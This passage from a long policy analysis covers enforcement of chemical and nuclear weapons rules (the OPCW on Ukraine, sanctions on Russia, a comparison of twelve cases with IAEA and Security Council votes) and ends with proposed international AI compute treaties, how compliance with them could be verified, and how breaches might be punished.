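None of the three reports identifies who used the chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff told the Executive Council that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Chemistry World nonetheless ran the headline *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. According to TASS, Russia's mission argued that technical assistance does not cover interviewing witnesses, and it called the grenades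 "alleged trophies". Russian manufacture alone proves little about who used them, since both armies capture each other's weapons.

### Ukraine's national report

On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian report on the grenade of 20 September 2024. The report was the first to connect the gas with Russian forces, according to Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026). The investigators relied on a video that they said showed the drone dropping the grenade, taken from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. They also traced grenades of this type from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front (UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*).

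Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov of the 345th Air Assault Regiment. They allege that his troops dropped at least seven gas grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). No court has tested the allegation.

The video matters most because it would be the Russian side's own record of the attack. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, says it is a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW's staff found that Ukraine's handling of samples and digital evidence met their standards, but they have not adopted Ukraine's conclusion. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and says it asked the OPCW in July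 2025 for help with its own cases (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

That November, Britain told the Conference that the next step should be "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the EU made a similar request, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

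The Conference could set up such a team by a two-thirds vote, as it did for Syria. A team for Ukraine would need 92 votes in favour if 46 parties voted against it. That looks possible, but many governments that dislike Russia's conduct would rather abstain than accuse it. The team would also struggle to gather evidence. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes an OPCW inspection there as almost impossible and predicts that any perpetrator would try to destroy evidence beforehand.

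### The penalties

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Britain and more than 20 other countries | Expelled 23 Russian diplomats from Britain and over 100 elsewhere, 60 of them from the United States |
| August 2018 and August 2019 | United States | Restricted exports of sensitive technology, then barred American banks from lending to the Russian state in foreign currency |
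| January 2019 | EU | Froze the assets of the two Salisbury suspects and two GRU chiefs, and banned them from travelling to the EU |
| October 2020 | EU and Britain | Sanctioned six Russian officials and a chemical research institute over Navalny |
| March 2021 | United States | Sanctioned seven senior officials over Navalny |
| May 2024 | United States | Sanctioned three state bodies and four companies after concluding that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine |
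| October 2024 | Britain | Sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, Igor Kirillov |
| May 2025 | EU | Sanctioned three military bodies over Ukraine |

None of these measures needed a vote at the UN. Russia answered the expulsions by sending home a similar number of diplomats. The American sanctions of 2018 and 2019 came from a 1991 law that obliges the president to impose sanctions once the government determines that a state has used chemical weapons. The law also requires a second round after three months unless the state gives assurances and accepts inspections. These sanctions were the closest thing to an automatic penalty against a permanent member, but the second round came nine months late.

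A bomb killed Kirillov in Moscow in December 2024, a day after Ukrainian prosecutors accused him of ordering chemical attacks. Officials of Ukraine's security service told reporters that the service was responsible.

Russia also lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council. In 2023 it won 65 votes, one short of the number it needed, and it failed again in 2024 and 2025. In its fourth failed attempt, on 24 November 2026, Russia received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Russian and Ukrainian news agencies reported the same figures, in TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* and Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

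Russia lost its seat on the OPCW Executive Council in an election, but it keeps its vote in the Conference. Tarabrin complained that countries with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). If he is right, they can block any decision of substance, because those decisions need a two-thirds majority. The Conference could suspend Russia's voting rights as it did Syria's, but in Syria's case it had a report from the OPCW's own investigators that named the Syrian air force as responsible.

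### What the penalties changed

The expulsions came within weeks of the Salisbury attack, much faster than anything the Council did about Iraq or Syria. If the governments that blame Russia are right, the expulsions did not deter it from using chemical weapons again. The attack on Navalny came two and a half years later, and the use of gas in Ukraine was on a far larger scale. No further Novichok attack in Britain has come to light, but nobody knows whether Russia planned one.

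Ukraine's running totals are the only long data series on reported chemical weapons use at the front. The figures come from Chemistry World, The Straits Times, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025) and Ukraine's statement to the Executive Council (2026).

| Total up to | Incidents Ukraine had recorded | Rough monthly average since the previous total |
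|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | more than 4,600 | 230 (since February 2023) |
| February 2025 | more than 6,900 | 575 |
| March 2026 | more than 12,500 | 430 |
| November 2026 | more than 14,000 | 190 |

The rate more than doubled in the months after the American and British sanctions of 2024. It seems to have fallen in 2026, but the totals are rounded and the course of the fighting could be the cause. The totals also include many incidents in which nobody identified the chemical. The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukrainian specialists could identify the substance in only 15 of 323 cases in October 2024.

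By then, the sanctions for chemical weapons added little to those Russia already faced. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT. Sanctioning a military laboratory as well was unlikely to change a commander's decision to use tear gas against a trench. Losing elections to the OPCW Executive Council may matter more to Moscow than the legal effect suggests, since Russia has stood for the seat every year and protested the results. But it has not tried to win back votes by offering to admit inspectors or stop using tear gas.

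## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There were twelve cases between 1984 and 2026, counting Iraq, Iran and Syria twice each. The table lists votes as for–against–abstaining. Each interval runs from the first finding to the first sanctions that the Council ordered. Where no governing body judged a chemical attack at the time, the date given is that of the first report confirming it. The veto column counts drafts about the weapons or the experts monitoring them.

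| Case | First finding | Referral | First mandatory sanctions | Vetoes | Force | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical attacks | March 1984 | Secretary-General sent the report, March 1984 | None | 0 | None | Attacks on Iran ended with the 1988 ceasefire |
| Iraq, nuclear | 18 July 1991 | Same month | August 1990, over Kuwait (11 months before) | 0 | 1991, 1998, 2003 | Invasion removed the government in 2003 |
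| Romania | June 1992, no vote | For information | None | 0 | None | Closed at once; new government had reported it |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 (2 against, 4 abstaining) | Same day | 14 October 2006 (13 years 6 months) | 2 | None | Open; around 50 warheads |
| Libya | 10 March 2004 | For information | None | 0 | None over the weapons | Closed in 2008 |
| South Korea | None; chair's statement, November 2004 | None | None | 0 | None | Closed in 2007 |
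| Egypt | None; chair's statement, 2005 | None | None | 0 | None | Closed in 2008 |
| Iran, first case | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) | 23 December 2006 (15 months) | 0 | None | Deal in 2015; United States left in 2018 |
| Syria, reactor | 9 June 2011 (17–6–11) | Same day | None | 0 | September 2007, before the finding | Closed in 2026, after Assad's fall |
| Syria, chemical attacks | 16 September 2013 | Council acted without one | None | 6 | 2017, 2018 | Assad fell in 2024; search continues |
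| Russia | None against Russia; chemical confirmed in 2018 | None | None | 0 | None | Open |
| Iran, second case | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) | 27 September 2025, by snapback (3½ months) | 1 | From the next day | Open |

The Council's sanctions followed a finding in three of the twelve cases. In North Korea's case, they came only after a nuclear test. Iran's first case came closest to the procedure in the Statute, though the Board made its finding more than two years after it received its first written report on the breaches. Sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 through snapback, which did not depend on the Board's finding. Findlay concluded in 2015 that no case had followed the Statute's straightforward path and that every one had caused political controversy.

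The UN Security Council has never authorised force because of a finding that a state violated its obligations. Israel bombed Syria's reactor almost four years before the IAEA Board found Syria in violation, and attacked Iran the day after the Board made a similar finding there. The United States struck Syria in 2017 without waiting for inspectors.

### Whether stronger evidence moved votes

The governments with the strongest evidence against them did not always fare worst. Iraq's gas attacks were as well proven as any violation in the table, but the Council did not punish Iraq for them. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that no longer existed.

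Iran is a closer test because the Board voted on the same dispute repeatedly. The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), two pages on The Iran Primer, a website run by the United States Institute of Peace.

| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | What had happened since the previous vote shown |
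|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | – |
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Iran had still not explained the uranium traces |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | The IAEA had tied three sites to a secret nuclear programme |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Bombing; Iran had closed the damaged plants to inspectors |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Ten more months without an account of the uranium |

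The Board's membership changes each September, so the same 35 states were members for the votes in November 2024 and June 2025. Between those votes, Grossi delivered the agency's fullest assessment yet of Iran's hidden work, but the number in favour stayed at 19. The drop in abstentions may mean nothing. AFP reported that Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote in June because they had fallen behind on their dues. The sponsors could argue that keeping all 19 votes was a gain, because the June resolution was harsher in making a formal finding.

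The same 35 states also voted in November 2025 and September 2026. The sponsors gained four votes the second time, apparently from states that had abstained, even though a referral is a stronger step than a demand for information. Inspectors had found nothing new at the old sites, but Iran had kept refusing to account for its uranium while the sponsors repeatedly postponed the referral. Governments in the middle seem to have responded more to Iran's conduct than to laboratory results, though the meetings are closed and few governments explain their votes.

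Evidence may have changed a few votes at the OPCW. In June 2018, 24 parties opposed giving the organisation the power to name attackers. In April 2021, after its team had named the Syrian air force as an attacker, only 15 opposed suspending Syria. The comparison is rough because the two votes were on different questions.

New information, such as the 2007 American judgement and the 2009 exposure of Fordow, also affected how hard Russia and China resisted sanctions on Iran, but neither government changed its basic position. China did change its vote on North Korea after a nuclear test there.

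Most governments that refused to act did not dispute the measurements. The disagreement was usually about what to do. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, reaches the same conclusion in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which reviews the eight nuclear cases up to that year. He writes that no member state openly challenged the staff's technical findings. This is true only of states other than the accused, since North Korea and Syria both disputed the agency's samples. He also writes that the Board reached each finding by an overwhelming majority, but only 22 of its 35 members voted against Iran in 2005, and only 17 voted against Syria.

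Russia's and Iran's objections also changed over time. In 2016 Russia disputed the conclusions about Syria's chlorine attacks. In October 2017 it wanted to see the next report before renewing the investigators' mandate, and once the report appeared it objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. In 2018 it denied that the OPCW had the power to name attackers. Iran first argued that inspectors had never used the word non-compliance, then that the Board had closed the file in 2015, and in 2026 that the alleged violations resulted from the attacks on Iran. Its spokesman also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support, IntelliNews reported.

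Some of these objections were sound, and a government can have several honest reasons for the same vote. But when a government's objection is answered and it raises another and votes the same way, the evidence probably did not decide its vote.

### Protection by a permanent member

Protection by a permanent member of the Security Council explains more of the outcomes in the table. China shielded North Korea, Russia shielded Syria, and Russia can shield itself. Nearly every permanent member backed Iraq in the 1980s, but in 1991 Iraq had no protector, and all five jointly sponsored the finding against it.

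The number of vetoes is a poor measure of how well a violator is protected, because protection is most effective when other governments don't even try to pass sanctions. Russia vetoed all nine drafts counted in the table, and China joined it in three. Nobody cast a veto over Iraq's gas attacks, Syria's reactor or the Novichok poisonings, because no government put a sanctions resolution to a vote.

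All nine vetoes date from February 2017 or later. Between 2006 and 2017, Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea and Iran, after weakening several of them. Both had ties with these countries throughout, so those ties cannot explain the change. Relations among the permanent members had worsened, and by 2024 Russia needed North Korean shells. An agreement that relies on a permanent member's goodwill at signing may therefore need enforcing after that goodwill is gone.

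Protection also works inside the Board, where no member has a veto. South Korea's diplomats lobbied successfully against a finding, and its American ally said little in public. But protection doesn't explain why Romania and Libya escaped punishment, since neither had a significant patron. They escaped it because they let inspectors in.

### Leverage held before the finding

The countries that gave something up mostly did so when others already had leverage over them. Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo. Libya wanted an end to its isolation. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and on foreign suppliers for its reactors. Syria surrendered most of its chemical stockpile in 2013 because American ships were ready to fire.

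Miller (2017) argues more generally, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, that civil nuclear programmes attract monitoring, which can reveal weapons work, and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. South Korea fits this argument well. Iran fits it less well, because dependence gives leverage only to the supplier, who may not want to use it. Russia supplied Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and made sure that the Council's sanctions did not obstruct it.

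Governments can also build leverage after a finding, but the violator continues its program in the meantime. Iran kept adding centrifuges until the oil sanctions brought it to a deal. By the time North Korea offered to close Yongbyon in 2019, it already had enough fissile material for dozens of weapons.

Pressure also fails if the violator does not expect compliance to end it. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, with government export credits and guarantees for companies that resume trade and clearer law on what business they may do. He also suggests putting nuclear matters ahead of other disputes, even if that means lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. The United States did roughly the reverse with Iraq in the 1990s, when it said disarmament alone would not end the embargo. It also abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still confirming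 Iran's compliance.

### Whether the violator already had a weapon

States have bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon, but not in North Korea, which has them. This suggests that a violator is safe from attack once it has a weapon, and North Korea has drawn this lesson in its statements about Libya and Iraq.

Nuclear weapons only partly explain why some violators were not attacked. When US Defense Secretary William Perry decided against bombing Yongbyon in 1994, North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two weapons. He mainly feared an attack on the South, where North Korea could do enormous damage without nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons gave less protection. Syria had them when the United States threatened to strike it in 2013 and when it struck in 2017. Russia is safe from such strikes because of its nuclear arsenal.

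Having a weapon did not protect North Korea from sanctions either. But by then sanctions could no longer prevent what the inspectors had warned about in 1993, and none since have persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons.

The cases suggest that having a powerful protector usually determined whether the Council acted against a violator, while the violator's decision to give way usually depended on how much leverage others had over it. Twelve cases are too few to separate the four explanations properly. The explanations also overlap, since a country with a powerful protector is usually harder to put under pressure.

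### Sanctions and the states that never started

These cases include only governments whose violations became known. They leave out any government that considered acquiring a weapon but decided against it because of the likely penalty. If many did, the table makes penalties look less effective than they are.

Miller tries to measure this hidden effect in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He tested his argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and he studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

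The states most easily deterred are those that depend on the United States for trade or protection, because they have the most to lose. Only isolated, inward-looking governments go ahead, and sanctions work worst on them. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters fifteen. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A list of sanctions imposed would show one success in five, although the policy had stopped sixteen of the twenty governments.

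The decline in new weapons programmes fits the argument. Nearly a dozen states began one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. South Korea and Egypt, which both relied on American support, appear in the table only for laboratory-scale work.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, allows an exception for programmes already under way. Miller uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop such a programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Pakistan nevertheless tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so it is at best an example of temporary restraint.

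Other scholars accept the main finding but question how much credit American sanctions deserve. In *Roundtable XI-9*, a review of Miller's 2018 book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) praise its handling of selection effects. One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann, says the book implies that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy. Julia Macdonald points out that the main supplier countries began coordinating their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time. A government that gave up on a bomb in 1980 may have done so because it feared sanctions or because it could not buy the equipment.

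Andrew Coe objects that the book neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if Washington had let its allies build bombs, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same. Neither side would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so the two superpowers worked together to stop any other state from building bombs. If he is right, the threat of punishment deterred states in a period when the two strongest powers wanted the same result, and it might deter fewer now that they do not. Miller's data also end in 2000, before the vetoes.

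The table has a second gap, because it includes only violations that came to light. Heinonen notes that ordinary inspection uncovered only two of the eight nuclear cases, North Korea and Egypt. Romania, Libya and South Korea reported themselves, though South Korea did so after years of questions. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, the first information came from outside the agency. None of the eight had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. Nobody knows how many violations remain hidden, and Syria's 73 tonnes of uranium went unnoticed until a new government declared it.

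### Comparative studies of strikes

Attacks on nuclear plants have a longer history than the table shows. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, mostly during wars already under way.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses data on every such strike between 1941 and 2000 and on every case in which a government seriously considered one and held back. Including the cases without a strike reduces the selection problem, because looking only at completed strikes would not show why other governments decided against them. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not generally deter attackers. The belief that the other state might use a nuclear weapon, or behave more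 aggressively once it had one, matters more. Perry's decision in 1994 is an exception, because he feared retaliation against South Korea.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, are cautious about whether strikes work. They report that some attacks did hinder the target's ability to build a bomb. It helped that the programme was concentrated in one place, that the attackers knew where it was, and that the attack sometimes scared off foreign suppliers. Iran met none of these conditions. Its programme was spread out, it might have had hidden plants, and it had its own experts to rebuild them.

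They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. But the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, the year before the bombing. The rest of the forecast has held up fairly well. The bombers wrecked the known enrichment plants but may have missed much of the enriched uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the most enriched material remains at one site, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

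Scholars disagree about how the raid on Osirak affected suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps say that France refused to help Iraq after the raid. Reiter thinks France was already turning away from Iraq. In the late 1970s it had decided to offer a new fuel enriched to about 7 per cent, which is no use in a bomb. In May 1981, a month before the raid, it elected François Mitterrand, who was stricter about nuclear exports. The raid may have settled a decision France was already close to making.

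These studies rely on a record that probably makes bombing look more effective than it would be against an average target, because governments tend to strike where they expect success. The record also includes only two peacetime strikes before 2012. Iraq's weapons effort grew after the 1981 strike, as Braut-Hegghammer found, while Syria apparently never started again after it was bombed. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the bombing.

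### How cases came to an end

Four of the twelve cases ended or moved decisively after a change of government. Romanians overthrew Ceaușescu, an invasion removed Iraq's government, and Syrian rebels overthrew Assad, which opened up both the Syrian reactor case and the Syrian chemical weapons case. The new rulers had strong reasons to expose what their predecessors had hidden. No inspection agency brought about any of these changes of government, and the Board waited fifteen years and three months to close the reactor case.

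Negotiated deals ended or froze three other programs. North Korea's deal lasted eight years, and Iran's lasted less than three before the United States withdrew. Libya's deal held on the nuclear side, but seven years later two of the governments that had negotiated it were bombing Gaddafi's forces. All three deals depended on what a later American government would do, which neither the Board nor the Council could guarantee.

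South Korea and Egypt corrected their records without a change of government or a formal deal. According to Heinonen, the IAEA concluded in its statement for 2008 that the Egyptian issues were no longer outstanding. The two countries' violations were the smallest in the table, so we can learn little from them about how to handle large ones.

### The finding as a record

The argument for making findings even when the Council will not act is that someone may use them later. In 2025, snapback restored six resolutions that the Council had passed after the Board's first finding on Iran, so governments did not have to negotiate new ones. The OPCW's team passes its evidence on Syria to the UN body that prepares criminal cases. When Assad fell, inspectors already had a list of unresolved questions and more than 100 suspect locations to raise with the new government.

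A record can also do harm, as when the United States and Britain used gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence for war. Findings and censures have often led states to restrict inspectors' access. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after its referral in 2006 and cancelled the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 vote. It also began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow as well as Natanz after the November 2022 censure, according to The Iran Primer.

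Those losses are immediate, while the benefits may take decades and depend on a revolution. This is a stronger reason to time a finding carefully, especially where a government still lets inspectors in, than to never make one. Syria had shut inspectors out for three years when the Board voted in 2011, so inspectors lost little from the vote, and fifteen years later the finding helped a new government settle the case.

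## What proposed AI agreements say about checking compliance and about punishing breaches

No government has yet accepted an international limit on how powerful an AI system it may build. Researchers have drafted such limits, but their proposals explain how to detect a breach in much more detail than how to respond to one. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had announced any arrangement for checking the other's work.

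### What an agreement would limit

Companies create AI models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until it performs well. Runs that use more computation have generally produced more capable models. Many proposals therefore limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. ("Compute" on its own means the chips and the processing time.)

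The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put forward, the rules depend on the size of the run:

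| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report the code, the data and the expected total in advance; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The number 10²⁴ is a million billion billion. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations, so the draft would forbid training runs as large as some that companies have already carried out.

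It would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At top speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand running at half their top speed would take a little over three weeks.

An agreement could also check other things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a rule that developers must test, before widely releasing a new model, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The MIRI draft also bans some research, because better algorithms can make up for less computation.

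### Five ways to check a declared data centre

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 4,000 H100s. It declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit, but secretly carries out one of 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the declared run would take about three days and the real one about twelve.

**A chip registry** lists who owns each chip and where it is. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could record new ones as they leave the factory. In this example, inspectors would learn from the registry that the site could break the limit in about six days, but not whether it had done so.

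**On-site inspection** confirms that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also read the code before a run and could ask for copies of the model during it. But inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, and the company could change the code after inspectors have read it.

**Signed logs** would be records of the programs each chip ran, signed with a secret key stored in the chip's hardware. Anyone could check a signature, but nobody could forge one without the key. Accurate logs from all 4,000 chips would expose the extra nine days of training. However, the logs depend on the chip's maker, and China would have to trust keys that an American company had installed. Some chips already have such security features, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments may need to replace less secure chips.

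Inspectors can check a training run without trusting the company's chips by **re-running parts of the training**. The company saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that it can't alter the copies later without being detected. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on their own chips and see whether they get the same result. If a tenth of the intervals are false and inspectors repeat 30 of them, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9³⁰, about 4 per cent.

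That would catch a company that had falsified its records, but not one that handed over honest records of a three-day run and hid the second, larger run. To detect the hidden run, Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that measure the data centre's electricity use, so that inspectors can compare the declared work with the work the chips must have done. In the example, nine days of electricity use would be unexplained. The company might say it had used those days to answer customers' questions with an existing model, and inspectors would then have to check that claim too.

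**Cryptographic proofs** would reveal the least. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company convinces inspectors that a statement is true, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations", without showing them the model or the data. But a proof about one run would not help inspectors find other runs that the company has not disclosed. Producing the proof is also very slow. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a model with 10 million parameters (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training them takes many steps.

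| Method | What it would show about the limit | What would stay hidden | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The most computation a site could do | What the chips did | No international registry exists |
| On-site inspection | That the chips are present and the code looks lawful | Later changes to the code | Possible now, if a state gives access |
| Signed logs | Which programs ran, and for how long | Anything run on chips with a stolen or faulty key | Security features exist; rivals don't yet share a version they both trust |
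| Re-running, with power sensors | That the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the chips' time | Work that a company disguises well enough to pass the tests | Mostly research |
| Cryptographic proof | That one named run kept the rule | Every other run | Works for small models |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine several largely independent methods of checking compliance, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until there has been much more research and testing. They published the paper before peer review.

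### Chips that nobody has declared

All five methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break the limit would do better to train its model on hidden chips, much as Iraq, Iran and Syria hid parts of their nuclear work.

Finding a hidden data centre would depend on other evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. They reject relying on owners to volunteer their chips, because each country would assume the other was holding some back.

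They wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. A small one would be hard to spot. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and draw somewhat more than a megawatt, no more power than an ordinary factory might use.

The RAND paper deals with computing on a larger scale, in which thousands of chips are used for several months. At half speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in two months, five times the MIRI limit. A method that reliably detected computing on that scale could still miss a smaller violation of the treaty. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce a dangerous model.

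People are the other source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and staff interviews relatively simple, but they can't say how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. The MIRI team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced research, so intelligence agencies would have fairly few people to watch. However, a state that punishes informants severely could probably keep a project of a few dozen people secret.

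### Whether this would be stronger than nuclear or chemical inspection

At declared sites, AI inspection could become stronger than nuclear inspection. IAEA inspectors check seals at intervals, whereas secure logs on a chip could record all its working time. Developers could also prove compliance without handing over their most valuable secrets, which might ease fears of spying like those Iraq and Iran voiced.

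For now, though, AI inspection is weaker because much of it has only been proposed. The IAEA has used its seals, cameras and swabs for decades, and states have tried to defeat them. Nobody has tested signed logs or re-running computations against a determined government.

Computation also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. In North Korea, inspectors could sample residue from glove boxes, but if a company wiped its disks and removed its chips, inspectors would have no residue to sample. Chips have everyday lawful uses, which makes them more like chlorine than sarin.

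The amount of computation a violator would need to hide also keeps shrinking. The IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for uranium-235 has stayed the same, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, in two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that now needs 9 × 10²⁴, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough. They propose the ban on research mainly for this reason, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

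The claim that AI agreements would be easier to verify is a reasonable forecast for declared data centres, if the engineering succeeds. There is little to support it for secret data centres, and most of the serious violations in the nuclear cases took place at secret sites.

### Who would decide, and what would follow

| Proposal | Who decides | By what vote | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | Both must agree; either can veto | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
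| An "IAEA for AI" | An international authority | Not specified | Inspections, audits and limits on use; no stated penalty for refusing |
| Denying chips | The governments that control supply | None | No chips, or no access to rented ones |
| Sabotage | Any rival state that is able to do it | None | Cyberattacks, then possibly bombing |

The MIRI draft sets up a technical body to run the inspections and an Executive Council to supervise it. The Council shares only its name with the OPCW's Executive Council. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and others could join later. Scher and colleagues describe it as modelled on the IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto.

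Article III of the draft requires consensus for the Executive Council's own decisions and lets either member veto the technical body's decisions. For example, if the technical body ordered a company to pause a training run that showed worrying results, the company's government could cancel the order. The Executive Council also approves challenge inspections. If the consensus rule applies to these approvals, the United States and China could each refuse inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single state can block a challenge inspection.

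Under the draft, a declared run of more than 10²² operations can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. Either country can therefore stop the other's run by withholding approval, so a veto favours enforcement, as it did in snapback. Arguments about a violator's intentions delayed several nuclear cases. The draft avoids them by treating any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

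These provisions would help against a company or a small country, but much less against the United States or China, because each would sit on the two-member council that judges its own breach. Scher and colleagues say that enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and that countries could then turn to "other means at their disposal". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, describes measures ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. None of these would be easy to use against a nuclear power.

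MIRI's researchers make a stronger case for enforcement against countries that refuse to join. They argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and rented computing could deny all three to an outsider. This seems plausible while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all such chips, but it would work less well against China, which is developing its own.

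In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority, like an IAEA for AI, to inspect the most powerful AI projects, audit them and restrict how companies use the results. They did not explain who would punish a country that turned the inspectors away. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes an alternative, a single international project with a monopoly on building human-level AI. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation countries set up to run communications satellites together. A monopoly would remove the need to compare rival national projects, but the members would still have to stop anyone who started a rival project.

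### Denying chips

The United States already denies chips to China without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. No international body voted on the change, and China threatened countermeasures.

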